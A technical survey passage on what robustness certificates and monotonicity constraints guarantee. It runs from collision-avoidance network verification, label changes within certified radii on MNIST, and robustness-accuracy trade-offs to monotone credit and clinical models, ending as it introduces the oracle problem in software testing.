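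Closed-loop proofs exist for simplified systems. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, verified networks smaller than the ACAS Xu ones. According to Bak and Tran, the horizontal system had fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, and the analysis took 227 hours of processor time. Julian and Kochenderfer's method can allow for sensor errors, imprecise turns and pilot delay, which Bak and Tran's assumptions exclude. Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded system safe in about a minute, using the original networks at the same two speeds.

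Bak and Tran replayed their collisions on the networks, so their results don't show whether the table would have avoided them. Their search could also be run on the table, since it needs only an advisory for each rounded state. If it found a collision, a network that matched the table perfectly would have the same collision.

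## Can a certified robust network still be wrong about the task?

A robustness certificate can be correct while the network is wrong, because the right answer may change inside the certified region. The ACAS Xu networks could be checked against lookup tables, but for photographs and handwritten digits the reference is human judgement. Researchers have found many images within a certified radius that people label differently from the network.

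### Excess sensitivity and excess invariance

A network is too sensitive if its answer changes when the true class doesn't, for example when a few altered pixels turn "dog" into "cat". It is too invariant if its answer stays the same when the true class changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues drew this distinction in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) and argued that research had concentrated on excess sensitivity. Local robustness rules out excess sensitivity around a point but doesn't limit excess invariance, so even a constant function, which gives the same answer for every input, is locally robust everywhere.

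To show how much an accurate network can ignore, the researchers built one that also runs backwards. It turns a photograph into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. Its answer depends only on 1,000 of these numbers, which are the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They could therefore combine the scores of a dog photograph, for example, with the unused numbers of a ship photograph and run the network backwards to get an image. The image looks like the ship, but the network gives it exactly the same class probabilities as the dog photograph. This network was about as accurate as ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. For the larger ResNet-152, which can't run backwards, they found images of this kind by optimising the pixels.

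These changes have no size limit, so they don't contradict any certificate. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues went on to study changes of limited size. They start with a toy problem in which one defect causes both errors. The data are points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier should measure a point's distance from the centre, but it ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It is still almost 100% accurate on test points.

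An attacker can start on the inner sphere and increase an ignored coordinate until the point reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier will still output "inner" because of its excess invariance. The classifier also has excess sensitivity, since an attacker who starts on the outer sphere can stay on it while shifting the point's length into the ignored coordinates until the output switches to "inner". A robustness check would reveal the defect around outer points but not around inner points.

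### Changing a digit within the radius

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for label changes small enough to fall inside a certificate's radius. They used the MNIST digits, the only image task for which researchers had trained networks to be robust at large radii. Their automated method has three steps:

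1. Take a test image, such as a 1, and pick a class that it could turn into. For a 1, they always picked 7 or 4.
2. Rotate, shift, slant and resize the training images of that class, which leaves a 7 a 7, and find a version close to the test image.
3. Move each pixel of the test image towards that version, by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on the scale from black (0) to white (1).

For example, if a grey bar of brightness 0.4 were added to the top of a white 1, many people would read it as a 7. Jacobsen and colleagues described a network that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying. It is highly robust because rounding removes most changes below 0.5. But rounding also removes the grey bar, so the network would still classify the image as a 1.

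Tramèr and colleagues also tried changing a small number of pixels by any amount, and successful attacks changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One researcher edited 50 test images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people classified 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Permitted change | Automated images that people relabelled | Hand-edited images that people relabelled |
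|---|---|---|
| Each pixel by up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| A few pixels by any amount | 55% | – |

People had no trouble with the unmodified digits. For 98 of 100 images, everyone gave the same label.

The researchers then tested another group's network, which was certified to be at least 87% accurate on MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated images for that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people on 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people on 12%. People had kept the original label on the same shares of images, so the network seems to have kept its original answer almost every time, as its certificate required.

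If the 50 hand-edited images are typical, someone can change the true label of about 88% of test digits without leaving the radius. A perfect classifier would change its answer whenever the label changed, so its certified accuracy at this radius could be at most about 12%. The certified network has a certified accuracy of 87%, so for at least three quarters of the test digits, it must give a wrong answer somewhere in the certified region. With only 50 images, the 88% estimate has a standard error of about five percentage points, which doesn't affect the conclusion.

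A network without robustness training agreed with people more often than robust networks did. On images that had been altered automatically within a radius of 0.3 and that people had then relabelled, it agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained to be robust at that radius never did. At 0.4, the ordinary network agreed 51% of the time, and Binary-ABS, one of the most robust MNIST networks, agreed 8% of the time. Each comparison rests on a few dozen images at most, but agreement with people also fell steadily as Tramèr and colleagues increased the radius used in training.

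### Why the test images don't expose the problem

An overly invariant network can classify test images correctly if the dataset contains predictive clues that are hard to alter but have little to do with the task. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels is such a clue in MNIST. It helps identify an 8 even after changes of up to 0.4, although it presumably means little for handwriting in general.

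In one artificial dataset, the first feature is either −1/2 or +1/2, and its sign is the true class. The second feature is either −1 or +1. It could match the true class 99% of the time in the cleaned-up data that researchers collect, but hardly more than half the time in the wider world. A classifier that uses only the second feature is then 99% accurate on the dataset and robust at every radius below 1. However, changing the first feature by slightly more than 1/2 can reverse the true class without changing the classifier's output. A network can therefore have high test accuracy and a certificate at radius 0.99 and still be wrong about the task.

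In this example, randomising the ±1 feature during training would force the classifier to use the right feature. On MNIST, training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the researchers' networks agree with people more often, but those trained for large robustness radii still agreed less often than the ordinary network.

### A distance that matches the labels

For images, the largest change in any pixel is a poor measure of similarity. Moving the digit 1 sideways by a few pixels leaves it a 1, but the distance between the two images is 1 because some pixels go from white to black. Adding a grey bar can turn the digit into a 7 at a distance of only 0.4. Certifying robustness within a radius below 0.4 doesn't rule out misreading the shifted digit. A radius large enough to include the shifted digit also includes every other possible image, since no pixel can change by more than 1.

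One might hope to find a better distance. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. The argument runs in both directions:

- Given an aligned distance, store one example of each digit, ten in all. To classify a new image, find the closest of the ten. If the image is a 7, the stored 7 is closer than the other nine by definition, so the answer is always right.
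- Given a perfect classifier, define the distance between two images as 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. This distance is aligned.

An aligned distance and ten labelled examples would therefore fully specify the task of recognising handwritten digits, and nobody can write down such a specification.

A local robustness certificate does not need alignment, though. Alignment requires every 7 to be closer to every other 7 than to any 1, while local robustness requires only that all the images in one region share a label. An ordinary distance is enough for that if the radius is small, since almost any image within 0.01 of a clear 7 is also a 7. At such a radius, keeping the right label is a necessary condition on the intended function, and any counterexample is a real error. But enlarging the radius cannot make this condition sufficient, because the region takes in images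 of other classes long before it includes all the ways people write a 7.

Nobody can prove that a given radius preserves labels, because people can label only one image at a time. Researchers can only look for edits that change the label. At a radius of 0.3, hand edits changed 26% of the labels, and a more skilful editor might change more. The largest safe radius also varies between images. For example, a 1 with a slight hook at the top needs less change to become a 7 than a plain vertical stroke does.

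Tramèr and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that robustness within a fixed distance may be "inherently futile" as a route to general robustness. They found that networks trained for radii below 0.1 also did worse on their altered images than an ordinary network. These images lie outside the small region in which the networks were trained to be robust, so the result doesn't make the condition at 0.1 false, but it shows that training for a valid partial specification can make a network worse on inputs the specification doesn't cover.

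### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Networks trained to be robust usually classify unaltered images less accurately than ordinarily trained networks do, possibly because the two aims conflict. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that they do conflict for a simple artificial dataset with two classes, −1 and +1. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Many weak features, say 10,000, are each random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the class.

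Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak feature to its value for the other class, which makes this classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

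No classifier can avoid this trade-off. Here, an input is misleading if its strong feature has the wrong sign, which happens 5% of the time. A classifier with 99% accuracy errs on 1% of inputs, so even if all its errors are on misleading inputs, it must classify at least four fifths of those correctly. It can only do this by following the weak features. But the attacker can make any ordinary input look exactly like a misleading input from the other class. The classifier will then get at least four fifths of these altered inputs wrong, so its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%.

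*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits a network's error under attack into natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of original inputs that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across a nearby decision boundary. The paper's training method, TRADES, minimises a sum of two terms, one for accuracy and one that moves the boundary away from the data. In practice, engineers control the trade-off by setting the weight of the boundary term.

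In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), raising this weight from 1 to 6 on a subset of ImageNet increased accuracy under attack from 79.9% to 82.1% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.3% to 88.9%.

They nevertheless argue that the trade-off isn't inherent in real image data, because images from different classes are far apart. They measured the smallest distance between any two training images with different labels. If the region around each image extends less than half that distance from it, regions of different classes cannot overlap.

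| Dataset | Usual radius in experiments | Half the smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.106 |
| Street View house numbers, without three faulty images | 0.031 | 0.047 |
| Subset of ImageNet, without a few duplicate and noisy images | 0.005 | 0.09 |

When classes are separated in this way, a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust must exist. It gives each input the class of the closest image among all possible members of the classes. Suppose every dog image is at least 2*r* from every image of another class, and someone changes a dog image by less than *r*. The changed image is less than *r* from a dog image and more than *r* from any image of another class, so the classifier still answers "dog". The theorem does not apply to Tsipras and colleagues' dataset because its classes overlap. An attacked input in their example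 also has features that are far more common in the other class, so it is debatable whether a good classifier should keep its answer.

Yang and colleagues' theorem has two limits. First, the classifier needs the distance to every possible dog, not just the dogs in the dataset, so its construction assumes that the full specification is available. Second, the distances between existing images don't show where the labels change. People gave a different label to a quarter of the MNIST digits that Tramèr and colleagues edited by hand at a radius of 0.3, even though the classes are at least 0.737 apart, a separation that suggests any radius up to 0.37 is safe. It was measured only on the dataset, which contains no images like the edited ones.

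Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn from data, according to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024). Suppose the class depends on 100 yes-or-no features through an arbitrary rule, and one more feature reveals the class through a tiny signal. A learner can get perfect accuracy from that signal, but an attacker can easily reverse it. A robust classifier would have to know the rule, which has 2¹⁰⁰ separate cases, and seeing some of them gives no information about the others.

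The experiments by Yang and colleagues fit this explanation better than an unavoidable conflict. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, gave about 93% accuracy under attack on the training images but only 44% on test images. Much of the robustness the network learned around the training images therefore did not carry over to new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training to reduce overfitting, improved one TRADES network from 48.6% to 52.3% under attack, with slightly higher ordinary accuracy. The attack was fairly weak, so the true accuracies under attack are probably lower.

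### Where robust accuracy levels off

More data and larger networks have helped since then. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network on 500 million images, mostly synthetic. It classified 93.68% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, it still classified 73.71% correctly at radius 8/255, a record at the time. A stronger attack could lower that figure.

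To find out how far this approach could go, they trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula for the loss:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The loss never falls below *E*, however large *N* and *D* become. Assuming perfect synthetic images, this minimum corresponds to an accuracy of about 90% under attack. Reaching that accuracy would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs then available.

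Three of the researchers and the AI model GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network had got wrong. On average, the researchers gave about 64% of these images their original label. Assuming they would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit for networks.

This is because some of the attacked images no longer match their labels. The team called an image invalid unless at least two of the four raters, or one with high confidence, gave it the original label. By that standard 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters agreed on a different label, for example because a horse now looked like an animal of another class. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%.

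The two figures near 90% may agree partly by chance. One extrapolates far beyond any network trained so far, and the other depends on three people who knew the project and on images designed to attack one particular network. Still, the invalid images, about 7% of the test set, are a problem for the specification, because on them the benchmark counts a network's answer as correct when it gives a label that people would reject. This happens at a radius of 8/255, less than a third of what seems safe based on the distances between CIFAR-10 images.

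### Certified training in 2026

Measured accuracy under attack is higher than the accuracy researchers can currently prove. The table compares Bartoldson and colleagues' network with two of the small networks from the 2026 verification competition.

| CIFAR-10 network | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | survived four attacks |
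| Competition network (2026) | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | proof |
| Competition network (2026) | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | proof |

Robustness is hard to prove for networks trained in the usual way, so researchers use certified training, which makes the verifier's bounds part of the training. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes interval bounds for the region around a training image, as in the two-neuron example, and calculates the loss from the worst output within them. Training adjusts the weights until the right class scores highest even under these pessimistic bounds. This lowers ordinary accuracy, because the network is limited to functions for which crude intervals are fairly tight.

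Newer methods reduce the pessimism. One of them, MTL-IBP, uses the loss

$$L = w\,L_{\text{verified}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{attack}},$$

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1. The verified loss overestimates the worst case in the region. The attack loss underestimates it, because the attack may miss the worst point. Another method, SABR, passes only a small box around a strong attack point through the network.

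*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compared these methods with older ones across the full range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. Earlier papers usually reported one hand-tuned setting per method. With systematic tuning, SABR beat the best earlier results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by more than one percentage point in both kinds of accuracy, and MTL-IBP gained about two points in both on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255. At 8/255, the newest methods were only slightly better than plain interval bound propagation.

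They also tested the common practice of choosing the training settings that give the best results on the test images. When they chose the settings on separate images instead, every method did worse on the test images. Certified accuracy on new photographs is therefore probably lower than the published figures, including most of their own, which also come from settings chosen on the test images.

Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on larger radii, where progress has stalled. On CIFAR-10 that would mean radii of 8/255 or above, where some images within the radius no longer match the label the network has to give them.

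## What do monotonicity constraints secure in credit and clinical models?

A monotonicity constraint specifies a direction, and lenders and doctors often agree on directions. For example, more missed payments should not make a borrower look safer. A robustness certificate depends on a radius, which is harder to choose because nobody knows exactly how far an image of a digit can change before people read it differently. Engineers can also guarantee monotonicity for every possible input, which verifiers can seldom do for robustness.

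### Why lenders want monotone scores

FICO, the company behind a widely used American credit score, released data on homeowners who had applied for a line of credit secured on their home. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes 23 features from credit bureau records and a target that records whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years. The dataset comes with monotonicity constraints, which require predicted risk to rise with some features and fall with others. The remaining features have no set direction.

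Lenders care about the direction of each factor's effect partly because they must explain refusals. Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must tell applicants its decision within 30 days of a completed application. Warren Cohen, in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*, explains that a refusal must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying the score was too low isn't enough, and the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) gives the example of a bank that doubted whether an applicant's income would continue. The bank should not cite "insufficient income", because the current income was sufficient.

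A refusal letter may say "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short, so the applicant has to work out the direction. Suppose a lender's score rises with income up to $60,000, falls until $70,000 and then rises again. The lender refuses an applicant who earns $60,000 and gives income as the reason. The applicant gets a raise to $68,000, applies again and scores lower. The letter was accurate but misleading. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) argues for this reason that the scores from every credit model should move in the expected directions.

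Regulation B's notice rule requires accurate reasons, not a monotone score, and there is now less federal guidance on how it applies to complex models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in a 2022 circular that lenders must give specific reasons even when an algorithm makes them hard to identify. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) added that ticking boxes on a sample form doesn't satisfy the law if it misinforms the applicant. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first circular as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the second. The requirement to give specific reasons is in the regulation itself and still applies. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, Colorado will also require banks to show customers the data behind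 an AI-based refusal and let them correct mistakes.

Monotonicity also gives a kind of fairness between similar applicants. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two students who are identical except that one has a higher score, where admitting the other would seem unfair. But this compares only people who match on everything else, so a lender using a monotone score could still refuse one ethnic group far more often than another. Regulation B used to cover such outcomes through an "effects test". Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB removed the test, effective July 21, 2026. Monotonicity can't replace that test because it doesn't constrain how features are distributed between groups.

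Banks also review their models internally. In April 2026, US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on these reviews and rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers checks of a model's conceptual soundness and its results, but it isn't enforceable and is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Monotonicity suits such a review because a reviewer can test it without knowing any applicant's correct score.

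As with the couples' credit score, monotonicity constraints fix the direction of each constrained input's effect but not its weight. FICO's score gives payment history a weight of 35% and the mix of credit types 10%, and swapping the two weights would still satisfy the constraints.

### Building the direction in

Suppose a lender wants a score that rises with income *x* until *x* = 1 and then levels off, so that the score is min(*x*, 1) for incomes between 0 and 2. Methods for building monotone models differ in how well they can represent this function.

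The simplest method is to forbid negative weights, so that raising an input can never lower the output. But Liu and colleagues point out that ReLU networks with non-negative weights are always convex, so each extra dollar adds at least as much to the score as the one before. The lender wants each extra dollar to add less. The best convex approximation of min(*x*, 1), which rises and then levels off, is a straight line that is off by 0.25 in places. Min-max networks avoid this problem by taking minimums and maximums of several weighted sums with non-negative weights. In theory they can approximate any monotone function, but Liu and colleagues say they don't work well in practice.

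Several newer designs, including some that *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) cites, also guarantee monotonicity by construction. One approach keeps the weights non-negative but adds the mirror image of ReLU, min(0, *z*), which levels off. The lender's score is then 1 + min(0, *x* − 1), with no negative weight on *x*. Another trains an unrestricted network whose output is always positive and integrates that output to get the score, which can only rise because its slope is positive.

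A lattice model is a table with interpolation between its entries. With two features, each scaled from 0 to 1, the table has four corners, and the model might store 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Halfway along both features, the score is the average, 0.45. The model is monotone exactly when the stored value never decreases as one feature goes from 0 to 1 and the other stays fixed, which takes four comparisons to check. With 23 features, one table would have 2²³ corners, over eight million, so engineers combine many small lattices, and deep lattice networks stack them in layers.

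A boosted tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. When the training program considers splitting applicants by income, it rejects the split if the higher-income group would come out riskier. It also limits the values further down each branch so that a later split on debt can't reverse the order. With the other inputs fixed, no tree's output rises with income, so their sum doesn't either.

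Liu and colleagues instead train an ordinary ReLU network and then prove that it is monotone. For a network with one hidden layer, *f*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ max(0, *w*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ), the slope with respect to input ℓ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\ell}=\sum_i a_i\,w_{i\ell}\,z_i,$$

where *z*ᵢ is 1 if neuron *i* is active and 0 otherwise. A solver for mixed integer linear programs searches for the input with the smallest slope. If that slope isn't negative, the network is monotone everywhere.

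The lender's score is max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1), with slope *z*₁ − *z*₂, where each *z* is 1 if its neuron is active and 0 otherwise. Checking the signs of the weights would reject this network because one weight is negative. But the slope is never −1, because any income above 1, which activates the second neuron, also activates the first. The smallest slope is 0, so the network passes a check on its smallest slope. A sign check would also have rejected one network that Liu and colleagues certified, in which 42,972 of 100,000 paths from monotone inputs to the output had a negative product of weights.

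During training, their method penalises negative slopes at 1,024 random points per step. If they can't prove that the finished network is monotone, they multiply the penalty by ten and train again. For deeper networks, they prove that every pair of successive layers is monotone, which is sufficient but not necessary for the whole network to be monotone. Checking two layers with 100 neurons in the first took less than four seconds. The proof covers the whole input range, whereas the competition's machine-life benchmark covers monotonicity only around individual test points.

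Plots of individual features can miss monotonicity violations that a proof would rule out. Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict reoffending from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records, using a penalty to encourage monotonicity. For one person, plots that varied each of the four monotone features alone showed the score moving in the right direction. Changing several features together exposed a violation at inputs that none of the plots covered.

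### What the constraint costs

On a loan default dataset with half a million records, Liu and colleagues' network was 65.2% accurate, compared with 65.1% for a network with non-negative weights and 63.7% for monotone boosted trees. These comparisons don't measure how much accuracy a model loses by being monotone, because all the models are monotone.

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained boosted trees with and without monotonicity constraints on five public credit datasets, in three software libraries. He chose the constraints' directions from economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data, and left out features with unclear effects. He measured the loss in performance mainly by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. As a check, he also trained models with every direction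 reversed. The table gives his results for one library, XGBoost, as percentages of the unconstrained AUC.

| Dataset | Training cases | Features with a direction | AUC lost, chosen directions | AUC lost, reversed directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | about 4% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
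| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |

On the two largest datasets, the constraints barely reduced AUC. A loss of 0.2%, for example, would lower an unconstrained AUC of 0.800 to 0.798. On German Credit, the loss is indistinguishable from zero because the test set has only 300 cases, and with the CatBoost library the constrained model did slightly better than the unconstrained one. Koklev's confidence intervals come from resampling the test cases, so they don't include the variation from training on a different sample.

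The Polish data are the exception. The Brier score, which measures errors in the predicted probabilities, also worsened by about 13%. Koklev suggests that 41 constraints were too many for a dataset of that size. But correct constraints shouldn't do so much damage, because the model can still learn the true relationship, which satisfies them. Reversing the directions also did only 1.6 times as much damage as keeping them, so some of the chosen directions may be wrong for these data.

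Financial ratios make this likely because monotonicity is defined with the other inputs held fixed. Suppose two of the features are profit divided by sales and profit divided by assets. Raising the first while the second stays fixed means that the company sells less for each dollar of assets. That isn't obviously good, even though a higher value of either ratio sounds like it should lower the risk of bankruptcy.

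### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that one of the models, a list of readable rules, contained the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that lowered asthmatics' risk.

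The project's neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. Their developers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to fix it but could not tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get more aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression, where anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

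Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which has 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their model adds up one curve per feature and a few for pairs of features. It reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. A doctor can delete or redraw such a curve.

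### Would a constraint have fixed it?

An engineer could require that asthma never lowers the predicted risk. Suppose that among patients with otherwise mild symptoms, 2% of those without asthma die. Because asthmatics go to intensive care, only 1% of them die, but 10% would die if they went home. The hospital sends home anyone with a predicted risk below 3%.

An unconstrained model predicts a 1% risk for the asthmatic, who goes home. The constraint requires the prediction for asthmatics to be at least as high as for other patients. Because asthmatics have a lower risk in the data, the best fit gives both groups the same prediction, slightly below 2%, and the asthmatic still goes home. The constraint stops the model from ranking asthmatics as lower risk, but it doesn't change the decision, because the data don't show how high an asthmatic's risk would be without intensive care. To estimate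 that risk, the hospital needs other evidence, such as records of asthmatics who went home.

A model could also still assign asthmatics a low risk through other features. The dataset records wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are more common among asthmatics. If only asthma is constrained, a flexible model can instead lower the predicted risk of patients who wheeze. Constraining those features too would help, but only for the ones someone thought to list.

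A constraint could also hide useful information. The strange asthma rule alerted the researchers that the data reflected the hospitals' treatment decisions. If they had imposed the constraint before looking at any unconstrained model, they would have missed this warning. Koklev recommends plotting the unconstrained model's response to each feature before adding constraints, which would preserve such evidence.

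### Predictive and causal monotonicity

The asthma constraint is false as a statement about which patients died and true as a statement about which patients need care. For patients who share the other features *x*, the two statements are

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma},x)\ \ge\ P(\text{death}\mid\text{no asthma},x)$$

and

$$P(\text{death if sent home}\mid\text{asthma},x)\ \ge\ P(\text{death if sent home}\mid\text{no asthma},x).$$

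The first is predictive monotonicity, which concerns outcomes under the care patients actually received. The second is causal monotonicity, which concerns what would happen after a particular decision. Here, hospital records directly refute the first, but they can't directly test the second because hospitals sent few asthmatics home.

Whether a model should satisfy a monotonicity constraint depends on its use. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the pneumonia model with the asthma pattern as good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under existing care, but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. Adding the constraint therefore makes the model worse for insurers.

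Koklev takes the large losses from reversed directions as evidence that his chosen directions match the true relationships. The test shows only that they match the patterns in the data. On the pneumonia records, the same test would favour the dangerous direction, because a model in which asthma lowers risk fits those records better.

Credit data can mislead in the same way. If a lender gives larger loans to applicants it trusts, larger loans may default less often. But a larger loan is harder for any particular applicant to repay, so a lender deciding how much to lend needs a model in which risk rises with loan size. Constraining the model this way would lower its measured accuracy but still be right for that decision.

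Some constraints in medical models are meant only for prediction. Liu and colleagues trained a model on 5,606 chest X-rays and required the predicted probability of disease to rise with the patient's age and number of follow-up examinations. Doctors order more examinations for patients who seem ill, so it is plausible to predict a higher risk for patients who have had more of them, but cancelling examinations would not lower a patient's risk.

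For other features, neither an increasing nor a decreasing constraint is right, even for prediction. In Caruana and colleagues' second study, which predicted hospital readmission, a few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but a hundred or more lowered it because many of those patients were on dialysis and under regular care. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, meaning it was unmeasured or assumed normal. A monotonicity constraint on the recorded number would treat these zeros as extremely low heart rates.

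Monotonicity constraints work best where the direction of an effect isn't in doubt and the data are sparse. The pneumonia model's predicted risk fell for patients over 100, probably because the data included very few of them. Caruana's slides show monotonicity as the remedy.

### Counting what remains

The table extends the count of the simplified lender's rules from three yes/no features to five and six. It assumes each feature has a favourable and an unfavourable value.

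| Yes/no features | All rules | Monotone rules | Share that is monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 | 20 | 1 in 13 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 7,581 | 1 in 570,000 |
| 6 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7,828,354 | 1 in 2.4 trillion |

Monotonicity excludes more than 99.999% of the possible approval rules for five yes-or-no features, but the remaining rules still give different decisions for many applicants. Consider the rule that approves applicants with at least three favourable features out of five. Of the 32 kinds of applicant, ten have exactly three favourable features and ten have exactly two. Changing the decision for any one of these 20 kinds leaves the rule monotone, so a lender who wants this rule has to specify the decision for all 20. Monotonicity then determines the other 12. With six features and the same threshold, it determines 29 of 64 decisions.

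If one of the five features has no set direction, as with some of FICO's features, the rule for each of its two values can be any monotone rule of the other four. There are 168 such rules, so 168² = 28,224 rules of all five features remain instead of 7,581.

The FICO data has 23 features. If each were yes/no, 1,352,078 kinds of applicant would have exactly eleven favourable features. A monotone rule can approve everyone with more than eleven, refuse everyone with fewer, and approve or refuse each kind with exactly eleven independently. So there are at least 2^1,352,078 monotone rules, though they are a tiny fraction of all possible rules.

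These counts are less informative about real models than they appear, because they give every rule equal weight. Most of the 4.3 billion rules are arbitrary lists of decisions that no lender would consider and no training method would produce from real loans. On Koklev's largest datasets, models trained without constraints ranked borrowers almost exactly as well as constrained ones. Excluding billions of arbitrary rules may therefore change little in practice.

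Counting the rules that remain has the same weakness, because the lender's data also rule out most monotone rules. If there are thousands of past borrowers of each of the 32 kinds, the lender can estimate every default rate directly and hardly needs the constraint. But real features take many values, so almost every applicant differs from every past borrower, and the constraint matters most for combinations of values that the data barely cover.

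How much the remaining rules differ also depends on who applies. For example, one monotone rule might approve applicants with at least two favourable features out of five, while another requires at least three. They disagree only about applicants with exactly two, who account for ten of the 32 possible combinations of features. That is 31% of applicants if all combinations are equally common, but far fewer if most applicants have either four or five favourable features or none. Two monotone models with the same test accuracy can still disagree about such borderline applicants.

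## Can relations between outputs stand in for known right answers?

A tester can check a monotonicity constraint by comparing two applicants' scores, without knowing the correct score for either. Software testers apply the same idea to many kinds of program and have measured how many faults it catches.

### Testing without an oracle

In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle or if using it would take too much effort. People often write a program because they don't know the answer, and some programs produce more output than anyone could check. Weyuker noted that testers can sometimes tell that an output is wrong without knowing the right one. The lack of a usable oracle is now called the oracle problem.

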